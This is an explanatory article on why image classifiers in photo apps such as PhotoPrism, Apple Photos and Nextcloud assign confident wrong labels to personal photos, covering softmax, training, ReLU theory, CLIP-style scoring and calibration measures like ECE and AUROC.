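# Confident Errors by Image Classifiers on Personal Photo Collections

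## How a classifier puts a label on a new photo

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one or more labels, such as "cat", "beach" or "bicycle", from a fixed list called its label set. Photo apps run classifiers on personal collections so that owners can search for "beach" and find beach pictures they never captioned. Nearly all of these classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them on other people's pictures, mostly from the web, and then ship them to phones, where they label photos the developers have never seen.

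The classifier reports a confidence score with each label, and many apps keep a label only if its score reaches a set threshold. A confident error is a wrong label whose score reaches the threshold. Researchers can count these errors on a test set because every picture there comes with a correct label, but a family's photo library has no correct labels to check against. If the classifier labels a dog "sheep," somebody may notice the photo in a search for sheep, but nobody will notice that it is missing from searches for dogs.

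### From pixels to a search result

PhotoPrism's *Label Generation with TensorFlow* documents the main steps this open-source photo manager uses to label a photo. Suppose a user adds a snapshot of the family cat under the kitchen table. The app's classifier, a small neural network called NASNet Mobile, takes square images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the snapshot isn't already square, PhotoPrism makes three square crops from it, then shrinks them to that size. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers per image.

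The network's successive layers turn these numbers into a much shorter list of numbers called features. Each feature rises or falls with some visual pattern that helped to tell the training images apart. A feature may track fur or a pointed ear, but most track patterns that have no simple name. The last layer holds a set of weights for every label. It multiplies each feature by the label's weight for that feature and adds up the products. The sum is the label's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A network with 1,000 labels produces 1,000 logits for every photo, whatever the photo shows.

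A formula called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The simplified example below uses three animal labels with logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Label | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
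| rabbit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |

The app takes the largest share as its answer: "cat", with a confidence of about 94%.

A ferret under the table would fit none of the three labels, but if its features produced the same logits, "cat" would still get 94%. Dividing by the total makes the three shares add up to 100%, with no share left for "none of these", so the 94% only compares "cat" with "dog" and "rabbit". Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so "cat" also gets 94% if we subtract 10 from every logit, even though logits of −6, −9 and −10 might come from a photo that matches all three labels badly. The gaps can stay wide on photos far from anything in the training data because of the mathematics of the network itself.

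After softmax, PhotoPrism applies rules that its developers wrote by hand and tuned over several months, because they found the raw class names of little use to ordinary people. One rule turns "tabby cat" into "cat", files "cat" under "animal" and sets its threshold at 0.3. If the photo's share for that label is above 0.3, the label goes into the index and a search for "cat" will find the photo. The threshold filters out photos whose shares are spread thinly over many labels, but it doesn't catch confident errors like the ferret at 94%.

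### How training sets the weights

Training sets the weights that produce the logits. The developer runs a labelled image through the network and softmax, then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's share. *Food Ingredients Recognition through Multi-label Learning* (2017) describes this loss as penalising the model when that share is far from 1. In the table above, the loss is 0.07 if the image's label is "cat" and 4.07 if it is "rabbit". The training software adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

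The loss reaches zero only when the network assigns 100% probability to the correct label, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits even on images that the network already labels correctly. Every training image also has a correct label in the label set, so the network gets no training in what to do when the correct label is missing. Withholding an answer does not lower the loss either.

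Much of the field has trained its classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that researchers sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Their annual competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, and "ImageNet classifier" usually means a classifier trained on this subset. From 2012 the subset had 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per category.

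The organisers drew the first year's categories at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. For 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. No category may contain another, so the list has Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs but no general "dog" category.

To find pictures, the organisers sent the category names to several image search engines. They lengthened some queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. Each picture therefore had a label before anyone checked it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls this the proposed label. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then received the definition of a category with a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that contained the object. The organisers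 kept a picture if a convincing majority voted for it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers had no list of alternatives. A worker shown a possible Eskimo dog could accept or reject that name, but could not propose "Siberian husky".

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. This figure measures only whether the named object is somewhere in the picture. It doesn't show whether the name is the best one, or whether other names on the list fit as well. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) traces two shortcomings of the labelling procedure to the use of a single label on images that need several.

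### What happens when the category is missing

The ImageNet competition's thousand categories include 120 dog breeds but leave out much of ordinary life, and the largest omission is people. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Pete Warden recalls that when he worked at Jetpac, the company demonstrated AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on a phone. People who tried the phone kept pointing it at their own faces, and the network would return something like "Oxygen mask" or "Seat belt". Warden attributes this to the competition having no labels for people, while most of the training pictures of masks and seat belts had faces in them.

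Faces recur in the pictures labelled "seat belt", so a feature that tracks faces helps to lower the loss on those pictures, and training gives it a positive weight for "seat belt". If the classifier had a category for faces, that weight would have gone there instead. Without one, a face alone raises the "seat belt" logit, perhaps above the other 999, in which case softmax gives "seat belt" the highest probability. The label is wrong but understandable, since faces and seat belts often appear in the same photograph.

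A count of the faces in ImageNet supports most of what Warden says. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) reports three categories of people among the 1,000 (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so his "no labels for people" is slightly too strong, though none of the three fits somebody holding a phone. At least one face appears in 17% of the 1,431,093 images. In 106 categories, more than half of the images have a face. Faces appear in 59% of the images in clothing categories and under 2% of those in bird categories.

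It is harder to establish whether networks rely on those faces. Yang and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with the faces blurred, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas. Yang and colleagues attribute these larger drops to the blur covering part of the object, since masks and harmonicas are worn over or held against the face. Warden's mechanism fits the dataset well, but this experiment cannot confirm it.

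Warden also recalls the same demonstration phone labelling a dinner plate "Toilet seat". He attributes this to the categories not including plates, which left the toilet as the closest white circular object. A later app for diagnosing plant diseases mistook a computer keyboard for a damaged crop. Warden is recalling individual cases rather than counting errors, and he does not report the confidence that came with each label, so these examples are better evidence that classifiers give plausible wrong answers than that they give those answers high scores.

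Warden adds that, even when the right label exists, a classifier scores a photo as if each category will turn up as often as it did in training. ImageNet has roughly as many pictures of a rare breed as of a common one. A household with one mongrel has very different proportions, so rarer breeds will be over-represented among the wrong labels.

### Changed conditions and unknown categories

Photos unlike those in the training data are called out-of-distribution photos, and they differ from the training data in one of two ways. In some photos, the subject belongs to a known category, but the setting, pose, light or image quality is unfamiliar. For example, the family cat may be at the back of a wardrobe, half hidden by coats and bleached by the flash, but "cat" is in the label set and is still the right answer. In others, the category itself is unknown. If a parent photographs a newborn's face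 and the app's classifier has ImageNet's 1,000 labels, none of them is right, and the app can avoid an error only by returning no label.

The two problems have different remedies. Training on more varied pictures of cats, including dimly lit ones, can teach a network to recognise the cat in the wardrobe. But adding more pictures of the same 1,000 categories won't give the newborn a correct label. A photo can also have both problems at once.

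*Understanding Images in Vision Framework* (Weinert, Chandra and Kamensky, 2019), a conference talk by Apple engineers for app developers, explains that the network's confidence drops when an object is partly hidden or when the light or angle is odd, and that users cannot search by label for an object outside the label set. If confidence dropped reliably in both situations, a confidence threshold would be an adequate defence.

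### Independent scores

Instead of using softmax, a developer can turn logits into confidences by treating every label as its own yes-or-no question. Each logit goes separately through the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + *e* to the power of minus the logit), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Training compares each number with a yes or a no for that label. Unlike softmax scores, these scores don't have to sum to one.

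Scoring each label independently, as sigmoid does, suits photos that contain several things. *Multiple Instance Learning Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2016) gives the example of an image with a person and a ping-pong ball. Under softmax the two labels compete, so the best score tends toward 0.5 instead of 1, whereas independent scores allow for several objects or none. *Are we done with ImageNet?* also reports that networks were more accurate when trained with sigmoid instead of softmax. However, *EUFCC-340K* (2024), on tagging museum and archive collections, cites earlier work in which softmax did very well with large label sets, even where each image had several correct tags.

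A classifier trained with independent scores can leave the ferret unlabeled. If its logits are −6, −9 and −10, the sigmoid gives "cat" 0.2% and the other labels less. Every score falls below any sensible threshold, so the app returns nothing, whereas softmax would have reported 94% for "cat". But if the ferret produces a logit of 4 for "cat", the sigmoid gives 98%, so independent scores don't guarantee that the app will return nothing when no label fits.

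### Comparing a photo with category names

Since 2021, many systems do not use a fixed last layer. One is CLIP, an image-text model built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both. Radford and colleagues trained the two networks on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image and its own text end up with similar embeddings and mismatched pairs do not.

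The developer writes a list of candidate names, usually putting each in a phrase such as "A photo of a cat", and the text network embeds each one. The phrase helps because a bare word can be ambiguous ("boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete), and it raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. The software measures the cosine similarity between the photo's embedding and each name's embedding, multiplies the similarities by a constant, and applies softmax. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's categories without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. It matched the accuracy of a well-known network that had used them all.

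Anybody can now edit the list of labels without retraining the model, but softmax still divides 100% among whatever is on the list. Radford and colleagues capped the constant that multiplies the similarities at 100. At that setting, similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24 become logits of 28, 25 and 24. The gaps between these logits are the same as in the cat, dog and rabbit table, so the top label again gets 94%, even though it leads the next by only 0.03 in similarity.

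*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, a later training method that scores each image-text pair independently, using a sigmoid instead of softmax. Independent scores could allow the answer "none of these", but according to *BiCLIP* (2026), people who classify images with such models typically still run a softmax over the candidate names at the end, which again forces a choice among them.

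### What the makers of photo apps disclose

Weinert and colleagues at Apple told developers in 2019 that the classifier the company was opening to them was the same network that powered search in its Photos app. It had more than 1,000 categories and gave each an independent confidence score. Because a score for "motorcycle" is not comparable with a score for "beagle", Apple used internal tests to set a separate threshold for each category. It deliberately left out abstract ideas such as "holiday" or "festival", proper names, adjectives, basic shapes, occupations, and anything that might offend.

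By iOS 16, Apple was using a shared image network trained on a few hundred million image-text pairs, with a small classification component on top, according to its article on the Neural Scene Analyzer. The first classifier had learned from a few million images, including stock photos. Search in Photos still used a fixed list of tags. It also accepted synonyms of the tags, and for a word with no tag, the app suggested the closest concept it could search for. Apple says it also checks for weak spots before release and adds training data to address them, including changed conditions such as poor lighting, older camera sensors and different resolutions.

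Apple's current instructions for developers show how much a photo's labels depend on the threshold. The sample app in Apple's *Classifying images for categorization and search* stores the labels that pass a filter and returns the pictures whose stored labels match the search term. Its default filter is set to catch 80% of the pictures that contain an object, and it will keep a category even if only one in ten of the resulting labels is correct. Apple warns that an ambiguous picture of a bear may be labeled "dog". Developers can make the filter stricter by changing one line of code, but the app will then miss more bears. The instructions do not give the settings that Photos uses.

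Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains that simple Google Photos searches such as "dog" bring up a page of results, while Gemini models keep working in the background on harder questions. Gemini is a multimodal language model, which means it accepts images and can write its own descriptions instead of choosing from a list. Google describes Ask Photos as experimental and possibly inaccurate, and keeps its "classic Search" for people who have not switched it on. The page does not name the classifier, label set or thresholds behind either kind of search. Google also offers app developers a labelling tool with more than 400 categories, but it is a separate product and does not show what Google Photos uses.

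The open-source apps disclose the most. PhotoPrism publishes its model and its rules. It also reports, in a guide to replacing the classifier, that two alternatives beat the built-in one in its own tests. Nextcloud, a system for running one's own file server, has a photo tagger whose project page links to a list of everything it recognises. Nextcloud says that version used an ImageNet classifier. The newer version in Nextcloud's *App: Recognize* can use a larger model trained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories.

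None of these documents gives the rate of wrong labels on users' own libraries. Apple comes closest because it tests its classifier partly on collections that imitate a typical user's library. However, it reports only an overall 10.5% improvement in average precision over the previous design, with no figures for individual labels.

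## Why the mathematics allows high confidence on unfamiliar photos

The formulas that produce the labels are public, and they show how a wrong label can score close to 100% even when the software works as designed. How often this happens on real photos cannot be calculated from the formulas alone.

### Softmax keeps only the gaps

Write exp(*x*) for *e* to the power *x*, so that softmax divides a label's exp(logit) by the sum over all the labels. Adding the same number *c* to every logit multiplies every term of this fraction by exp(*c*), above and below the line, so the factor cancels. Mathematicians call this property shift invariance, and it is why logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" give the same 93.6% as −6, −9 and −10. Dividing above and below by exp(cat's logit) leaves only the gaps:

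confidence in "cat" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3) + exp(−4)) = 1 ÷ 1.068 = 93.6%

The 3 is cat's lead over dog and the 4 is its lead over rabbit. The overall level of the logits has dropped out.

That level can help detect unfamiliar photos. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the natural logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all the labels, which gives 4.07 for the first set of logits above and −5.93 for the second. One example in the paper uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, for which it had no correct label. The levels were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Liu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the level would distinguish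 an unfamiliar photo from a familiar one.

Multiplying the logits by a positive number, by contrast, changes the confidence. Doubling 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" to 99.7%, and halving them lowers it to 73.6%, but "cat" remains the top label in both cases. The label depends only on which logit is largest, so two networks can agree on every label and still give very different confidence scores if the gaps between their logits differ in size.

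### Why training widens the gaps

On a training photo of a cat, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 with the halved logits, 0.07 with the original logits and 0.003 with the doubled logits, though all three sets give the correct label. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that scaling up the logits lowers the loss for every training image that the network already labels correctly.

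Training pushes each logit with a strength equal to the difference between the label's share and its target, which is 100% for the correct label and zero for the rest. When cat's share is 93.6%, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.064 and the other two down with strengths of 0.047 and 0.017. These pushes shrink as the gaps between the logits widen, but never reach zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights of a linear classifier keep growing for as long as such training continues, if some linear classifier can label the data without error. A linear classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, and on such data no finite setting of the weights minimizes the loss. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds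 about the same amount. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, cites an extension by Lyu and Li to certain deep networks, along with experiments on small images in which the correct label's lead kept growing after the networks had stopped making training errors.

Real training stops after a limited time, and most developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps them finite. The gaps still become very wide. *ADS-C* (2026) measured the top softmax share of three trained classifiers on their evaluation images. The median was above 99.999% on CIFAR-10, about 99.4% on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and about 99.96% on Tiny ImageNet. The images were of familiar kinds and the networks label most of them correctly, so a high score is often justified.

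The loss is computed only on the training images, so the network produces logits for any other photo using weights that were never fitted to it. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average size of the logits grew during training for both CIFAR-10 photos and pictures of house numbers, which the network never trained on. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photo and an unfamiliar image both got a confidence of 1.0. When they trained the network with a loss that ignored the size of the logits, the same two images got 0.66 and 0.14. These results support their view that the growing logits cause much of the overconfidence.

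### Far from the training data

The structure of many networks leads to high confidence on extreme inputs, even without any training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

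The proof treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Multiplying all the values by a growing number *a* moves the point along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin, where every value is zero. For any one image, each ReLU in the network is off if its input is negative and on otherwise. As long as this pattern of on and off stays the same, the network computes each logit with a fixed linear formula, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The patterns divide the space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

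These regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a fixed slope times *a*, plus a constant. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others, and the gap grows in proportion to *a*.

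Suppose the network has two labels, with logits of 0.3*a* and 0.1*a*. The gap is 0.2*a*, so the confidence in the first label is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2*a*)).

| *a* | Logits | Gap | Confidence in the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 10 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 50 | 15 and 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

The pixels keep the same proportions throughout, so the input contains no more evidence for the first label at 50 than at 1.

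The theorem says that for almost any starting image and any target below 100%, there is a scaling factor at which some label's confidence reaches the target, and that the confidence approaches 100% as the factor grows. It has these conditions:

- The network must be linear within each region. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers qualify, with ReLU or the similar leaky ReLU, and so do average and max pooling. The last layer must be linear and feed a softmax.
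- Within a region, no two labels may have identical weights on the pixels, since they could then tie forever. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.
- "Almost any" leaves out the rare directions in which two labels tie for the steepest slope.
- The pixel values must be free to grow without limit.

None of the conditions concerns training, so training can change how far out the confidence rises but cannot prevent the rise. Dividing all the logits by a constant to soften the scores cannot prevent it either. In the example above, dividing by 10 means the confidence reaches 99.995% at *a* = 500 instead of 50. Adding a "none of these" label with an ordinary logit does not guarantee that unfamiliar photos will receive that label, because its logit is also a straight line and may not be the steepest.

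*Exactness at Inference* (2026) relates the effect to where the training data lie. Training can adjust the boundaries between regions that contain examples, but no examples constrain the outermost regions. The paper fits small ReLU networks to the curve *x*² between −3 and 3. More data cut the error inside that range by almost a factor of ten, but the networks still continue as straight lines outside it. Even a line tangent to the curve at *x* = 3 would reach only 51 at *x* = 10, where the curve reaches 100.

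Some other designs avoid this rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues prove that in a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, all the logits approach zero far from the data, so ten labels would each get about 10%. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the theorem also does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, which keeps the logits within bounds by rescaling a layer's output separately for each image. Batch normalisation, common in older image networks, does not protect against high confidence in this way because it keeps the logits bounded only for the training data.

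### Ordinary photos are not on the far end of a ray

A pixel value in a digital photo has a maximum, usually written as 1. If a photo's brightest value is 0.8, we can multiply all its values by 1.25 at most, and if the photo has a fully white pixel, we cannot scale it up at all. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. Scaling is also a strange way to make a photo unfamiliar, because a brighter picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. A picture of a ferret differs from a picture of a cat in how its pixels are arranged.

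Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images and looked for the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had values above 1, the maximum for a valid image, so they then reduced those values to 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. High confidence on nonsense is therefore possible within the range of real pixel values. But at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which produces a washed-out speckle unlike any family photo. Fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that researchers search for because they get high confidence, don't resemble family photos either.

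Results on photographs were less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photos. On photos of house numbers, classrooms and other subjects outside its ten labels, the average was between 74% and 80%. That is high enough to allow many confident errors, but well below the theorem's limit.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two situations directly. For each method they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar ones passed too. One test used random values multiplied by 10,000. The other used six sets of images with valid pixels, including house numbers and classrooms but also some noise. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

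| Method | Far-away inputs that passed | Valid unfamiliar images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Training for even scores on a set of unrelated images | 100% | 11.7% |
| Scoring images by how closely their features resemble those of the training set | 0% | 38.0% |

The second method removed most of the errors on valid images but did nothing for far-away inputs. The third solved the far-away problem completely, yet more than a third of the valid images still got through. The behaviour the theorem describes is real, but it is largely separate from errors on realistic pictures. The theorem shows that a ReLU network has no built-in guarantee of low confidence on unfamiliar input. Finding out how often an unfamiliar photo gets a high score requires tests on photos.

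Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the idea that confidence rises with distance is misleading for deep networks. Training tunes a network's features to whatever separates the known categories, so an unfamiliar image tends to produce weaker features or unusual combinations of them, and both tend to lower confidence. They trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence contained visible traces of digits.

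Pearce and colleagues also examined why softmax scores sometimes fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Across five small image sets, a familiar image had a more certain score than an unfamiliar one 88.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They attributed 4.2 points of the 11.6-point shortfall to unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence areas of the softmax, a figure that includes the effect of overlap between the known categories. They attributed the other 7.4 points to feature overlap, in which an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same features as a familiar one. If a ferret produces the features of a cat, the last layer cannot tell them apart, however it computes confidence. The split depends on how well they modelled the features of the training images, since any error in that model counts as overlap. Both problems almost vanished in networks first trained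 on ImageNet, but the tests there were easy, such as telling pet photos from satellite images.

Their measure also doesn't capture how high the scores are, which matters to a photo app. It records only whether familiar images rank above unfamiliar ones. If every familiar photo scored 99.99% and every unfamiliar one 99.9%, the ranking would be perfect, but PhotoPrism's threshold of 0.3 for "cat" would still let them all through.

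### High confidence from a small lead in similarity

CLIP-style models compute logits by multiplying cosine similarities by a scale factor. The similarities always lie between −1 and 1, so the logits cannot grow without limit and the ReLU theorem does not apply. But a gap of only 4 between two logits is enough for 98% confidence, and the multiplication can produce a gap that large.

Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.24 with "a photo of a dog". According to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), CLIP's multiplier settled at 100 during training, so the logits are 28 and 24. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4)), or about 98%, and "dog" about 2%. Yet the photo's embedding is far from both text embeddings, at about 74 degrees from "cat" and 76 degrees from "dog".

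The multiplier accounts for nearly all of that confidence. With a multiplier of 10, the same photo would get 60% for "cat", and with no multiplier, 51%. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) proves that a larger multiplier never changes the top label but pushes its share towards 100%. CLIP needs a large multiplier because softmax could not otherwise give any name on a long list a large share. With 1,000 names and no multiplier, even a similarity of 1 for the right name and −1 for all the others would give the right name only 0.7%.

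Shift invariance applies here too. Similarities of 0.08 and 0.04 would also give 98% and 2%, although the photo would match both names much worse. The score also depends on which names the developer wrote down. If the photo shows a ferret and the developer adds "a photo of a ferret" with a similarity of 0.31, "ferret" gets about 95% and "cat" falls from 98% to 5%, even though the photo's similarity to "cat" has not changed.

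### Scoring each label on its own

The sigmoid turns each logit into a separate score. It is equivalent to a softmax between the label and a "no" option whose logit is always zero. Because that zero is fixed, the level of the logits matters again. The logits 4, 1 and 0 give sigmoid scores of 98%, 73% and 50%, while −6, −9 and −10 all give less than 1%. Adding "ferret" to the list of labels does not change the score for "cat".

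SigLIP, the image-text model trained with sigmoids, computes each logit by multiplying the similarity by a learned multiplier and adding a learned offset. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* starts the offset at −10 because nearly every image-text pair in a training batch is a mismatch. Suppose training ended with a multiplier of 100 and an offset of −26. A photo with a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog" would then score 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog". If both similarities were 0.2 lower, both scores would be practically zero, and the app could return nothing.

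| | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| What sets a label's score | Its lead over the other labels | Its own logit, compared with zero |
| Same amount added to every logit | No change | Every score rises or falls |
| Photo that fits no label | The scores still sum to 100% | All the scores can be low |
| Unfamiliar photo with the features of a known category | Can score highly | Can score highly |

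Independent sigmoid scores can still be wrong, because a ferret whose features resemble a cat's gets a high cat logit whether the network uses sigmoid or softmax. Far enough along a ray, each logit of a ReLU network changes linearly, so its sigmoid score tends towards 100% or zero depending on whether the logit is rising or falling. In the example with logits of 0.3*a* and 0.1*a*, both labels score above 99% at *a* = 50, whereas softmax would favour the first.

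The training data also introduce errors. SigLIP's training assumes that the text paired with one image does not describe any other image in the batch, which its developers call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains two photos of cats, each captioned "my cat", training treats each caption as a mismatch for the other photo and lowers the score of a correct description.

The offset also stops helping when users apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores, which *BiCLIP* describes as the usual practice. The offset is the same for every name, so the softmax cancels it, and one name can again get a high probability even when the photo matches none of them.

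A sigmoid does not guarantee calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, either. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared SigLIP with two softmax-trained CLIP-type models at recognising everyday postures. Rescaling the similarities by a single constant brought the CLIP-type models' confidence closer to their accuracy, but worked less well for SigLIP. SigLIP's top two labels also had closer scores, and its answers depended more on how the researchers worded the posture names.

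## How confident errors are measured

Ten invented photos with known correct labels are enough to show how the standard measures of a classifier's errors work. The classifier again has only the labels "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", so it cannot label the ferret or the hamster correctly.

| | Photo | Label | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat on a windowsill | cat | 99% | right |
| 2 | Ferret under a table | cat | 98% | wrong |
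| 3 | Dog on a beach | dog | 96% | right |
| 4 | Cat in a box | cat | 94% | right |
| 5 | Rabbit in a hutch | rabbit | 93% | right |
| 6 | Dog in snow | dog | 48% | right |
| 7 | Cat in a dark wardrobe | cat | 46% | right |
| 8 | Rabbit in long grass | rabbit | 43% | right |
| 9 | Dog asleep under a blanket | cat | 42% | wrong |
| 10 | Hamster in a child's hand | rabbit | 41% | wrong |

Each measure answers a different question about these photos:

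| Measure | Question | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of the labels are right? | 70% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | How far is confidence from accuracy, on average? | 16% |
| AUROC | How often does a right label score higher than a wrong one? | 71% |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | If the threshold keeps at least 95% of the right labels, what share of the wrong ones also pass? | 33% |
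| Coverage at a 90% threshold | What share of the photos keep their label? | 50% |
| Selective risk at a 90% threshold | What share of the kept labels are wrong? | 20% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) | What is the selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage? | 22% |

### Confidence against accuracy

The ten confidence scores average 70%, which matches the accuracy only because overconfidence in the top five labels cancels out underconfidence in the bottom five. The top five have an average confidence of 96%, but only 80% of them are right. The bottom five average 44%, and 60% of them are right.

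ECE stops such errors from cancelling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, calculate it by sorting the labels into bins of equal width according to their confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of labels. With bins 20 percentage points wide, the ten photos fall into two bins:

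ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.96| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.44| = 0.16

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100. The five-layer network was close to the diagonal. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The researchers warn that the diagram does not show how many labels each bin contains.

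ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A single bin covering the whole range would give our ten photos an ECE of zero. Small samples tend to raise ECE. If a bin holds one label with 80% confidence, its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, so there is a gap even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) recommends reporting an interval for this reason. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and Jerfel, 2019) compared several ways of computing calibration error and found that treating each category separately made the evaluation more effective.

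### How a good average hides overconfidence at the top

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photos. It gives 500 labels a confidence of 99%, but only 79% of them are right. The other 9,500 labels have confidence below 95% and are perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, which looks excellent. But an app that shows only labels with at least 95% confidence would show just those 500, and about one in five would be wrong.

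Overconfidence can also disappear inside a single bin. Suppose the bin from 90% to 100% contains these labels:

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| 99% | 500 | 455 | 91% |
| Whole bin: 95% on average | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though its most confident labels include 45 errors where their scores imply 5. This matters for softmax classifiers because many of their scores are close to 100% and fall in the same bin.

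Some measures isolate overconfidence. The overconfidence error in *On Mixup Training* (2019) counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the confidence. For the ten photos, it is 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.16, or 7.7%. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates overconfidence and underconfidence separately, without using bins.

A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes confident errors. If it gives 10,000 labels a confidence of 99%, about 100 of them will be wrong. *CropCop* (2026), on a classifier for plant diseases, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.58% on its test photos and 82 wrong labels with confidence above 95%, 18 of them above 99%. A low ECE therefore doesn't mean there are few confident errors. The counts don't prove overconfidence, since some errors at that level are normal. *CropCop* also cautions that its calibration figures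 apply only to photos like those in the test.

### Ranking right labels above wrong ones

A threshold works well if wrong labels have lower scores than right ones, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this ordering. The ten photos give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong label, and the right one scores higher in 15 of them, or 71%. The other six pairs all involve the ferret. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ordering would give 100%.

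*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that softmax confidence had an AUROC of 83% to 85% for three ImageNet networks, averaged over 77 test sets. Of these test sets, 75 consisted of digitally degraded photos.

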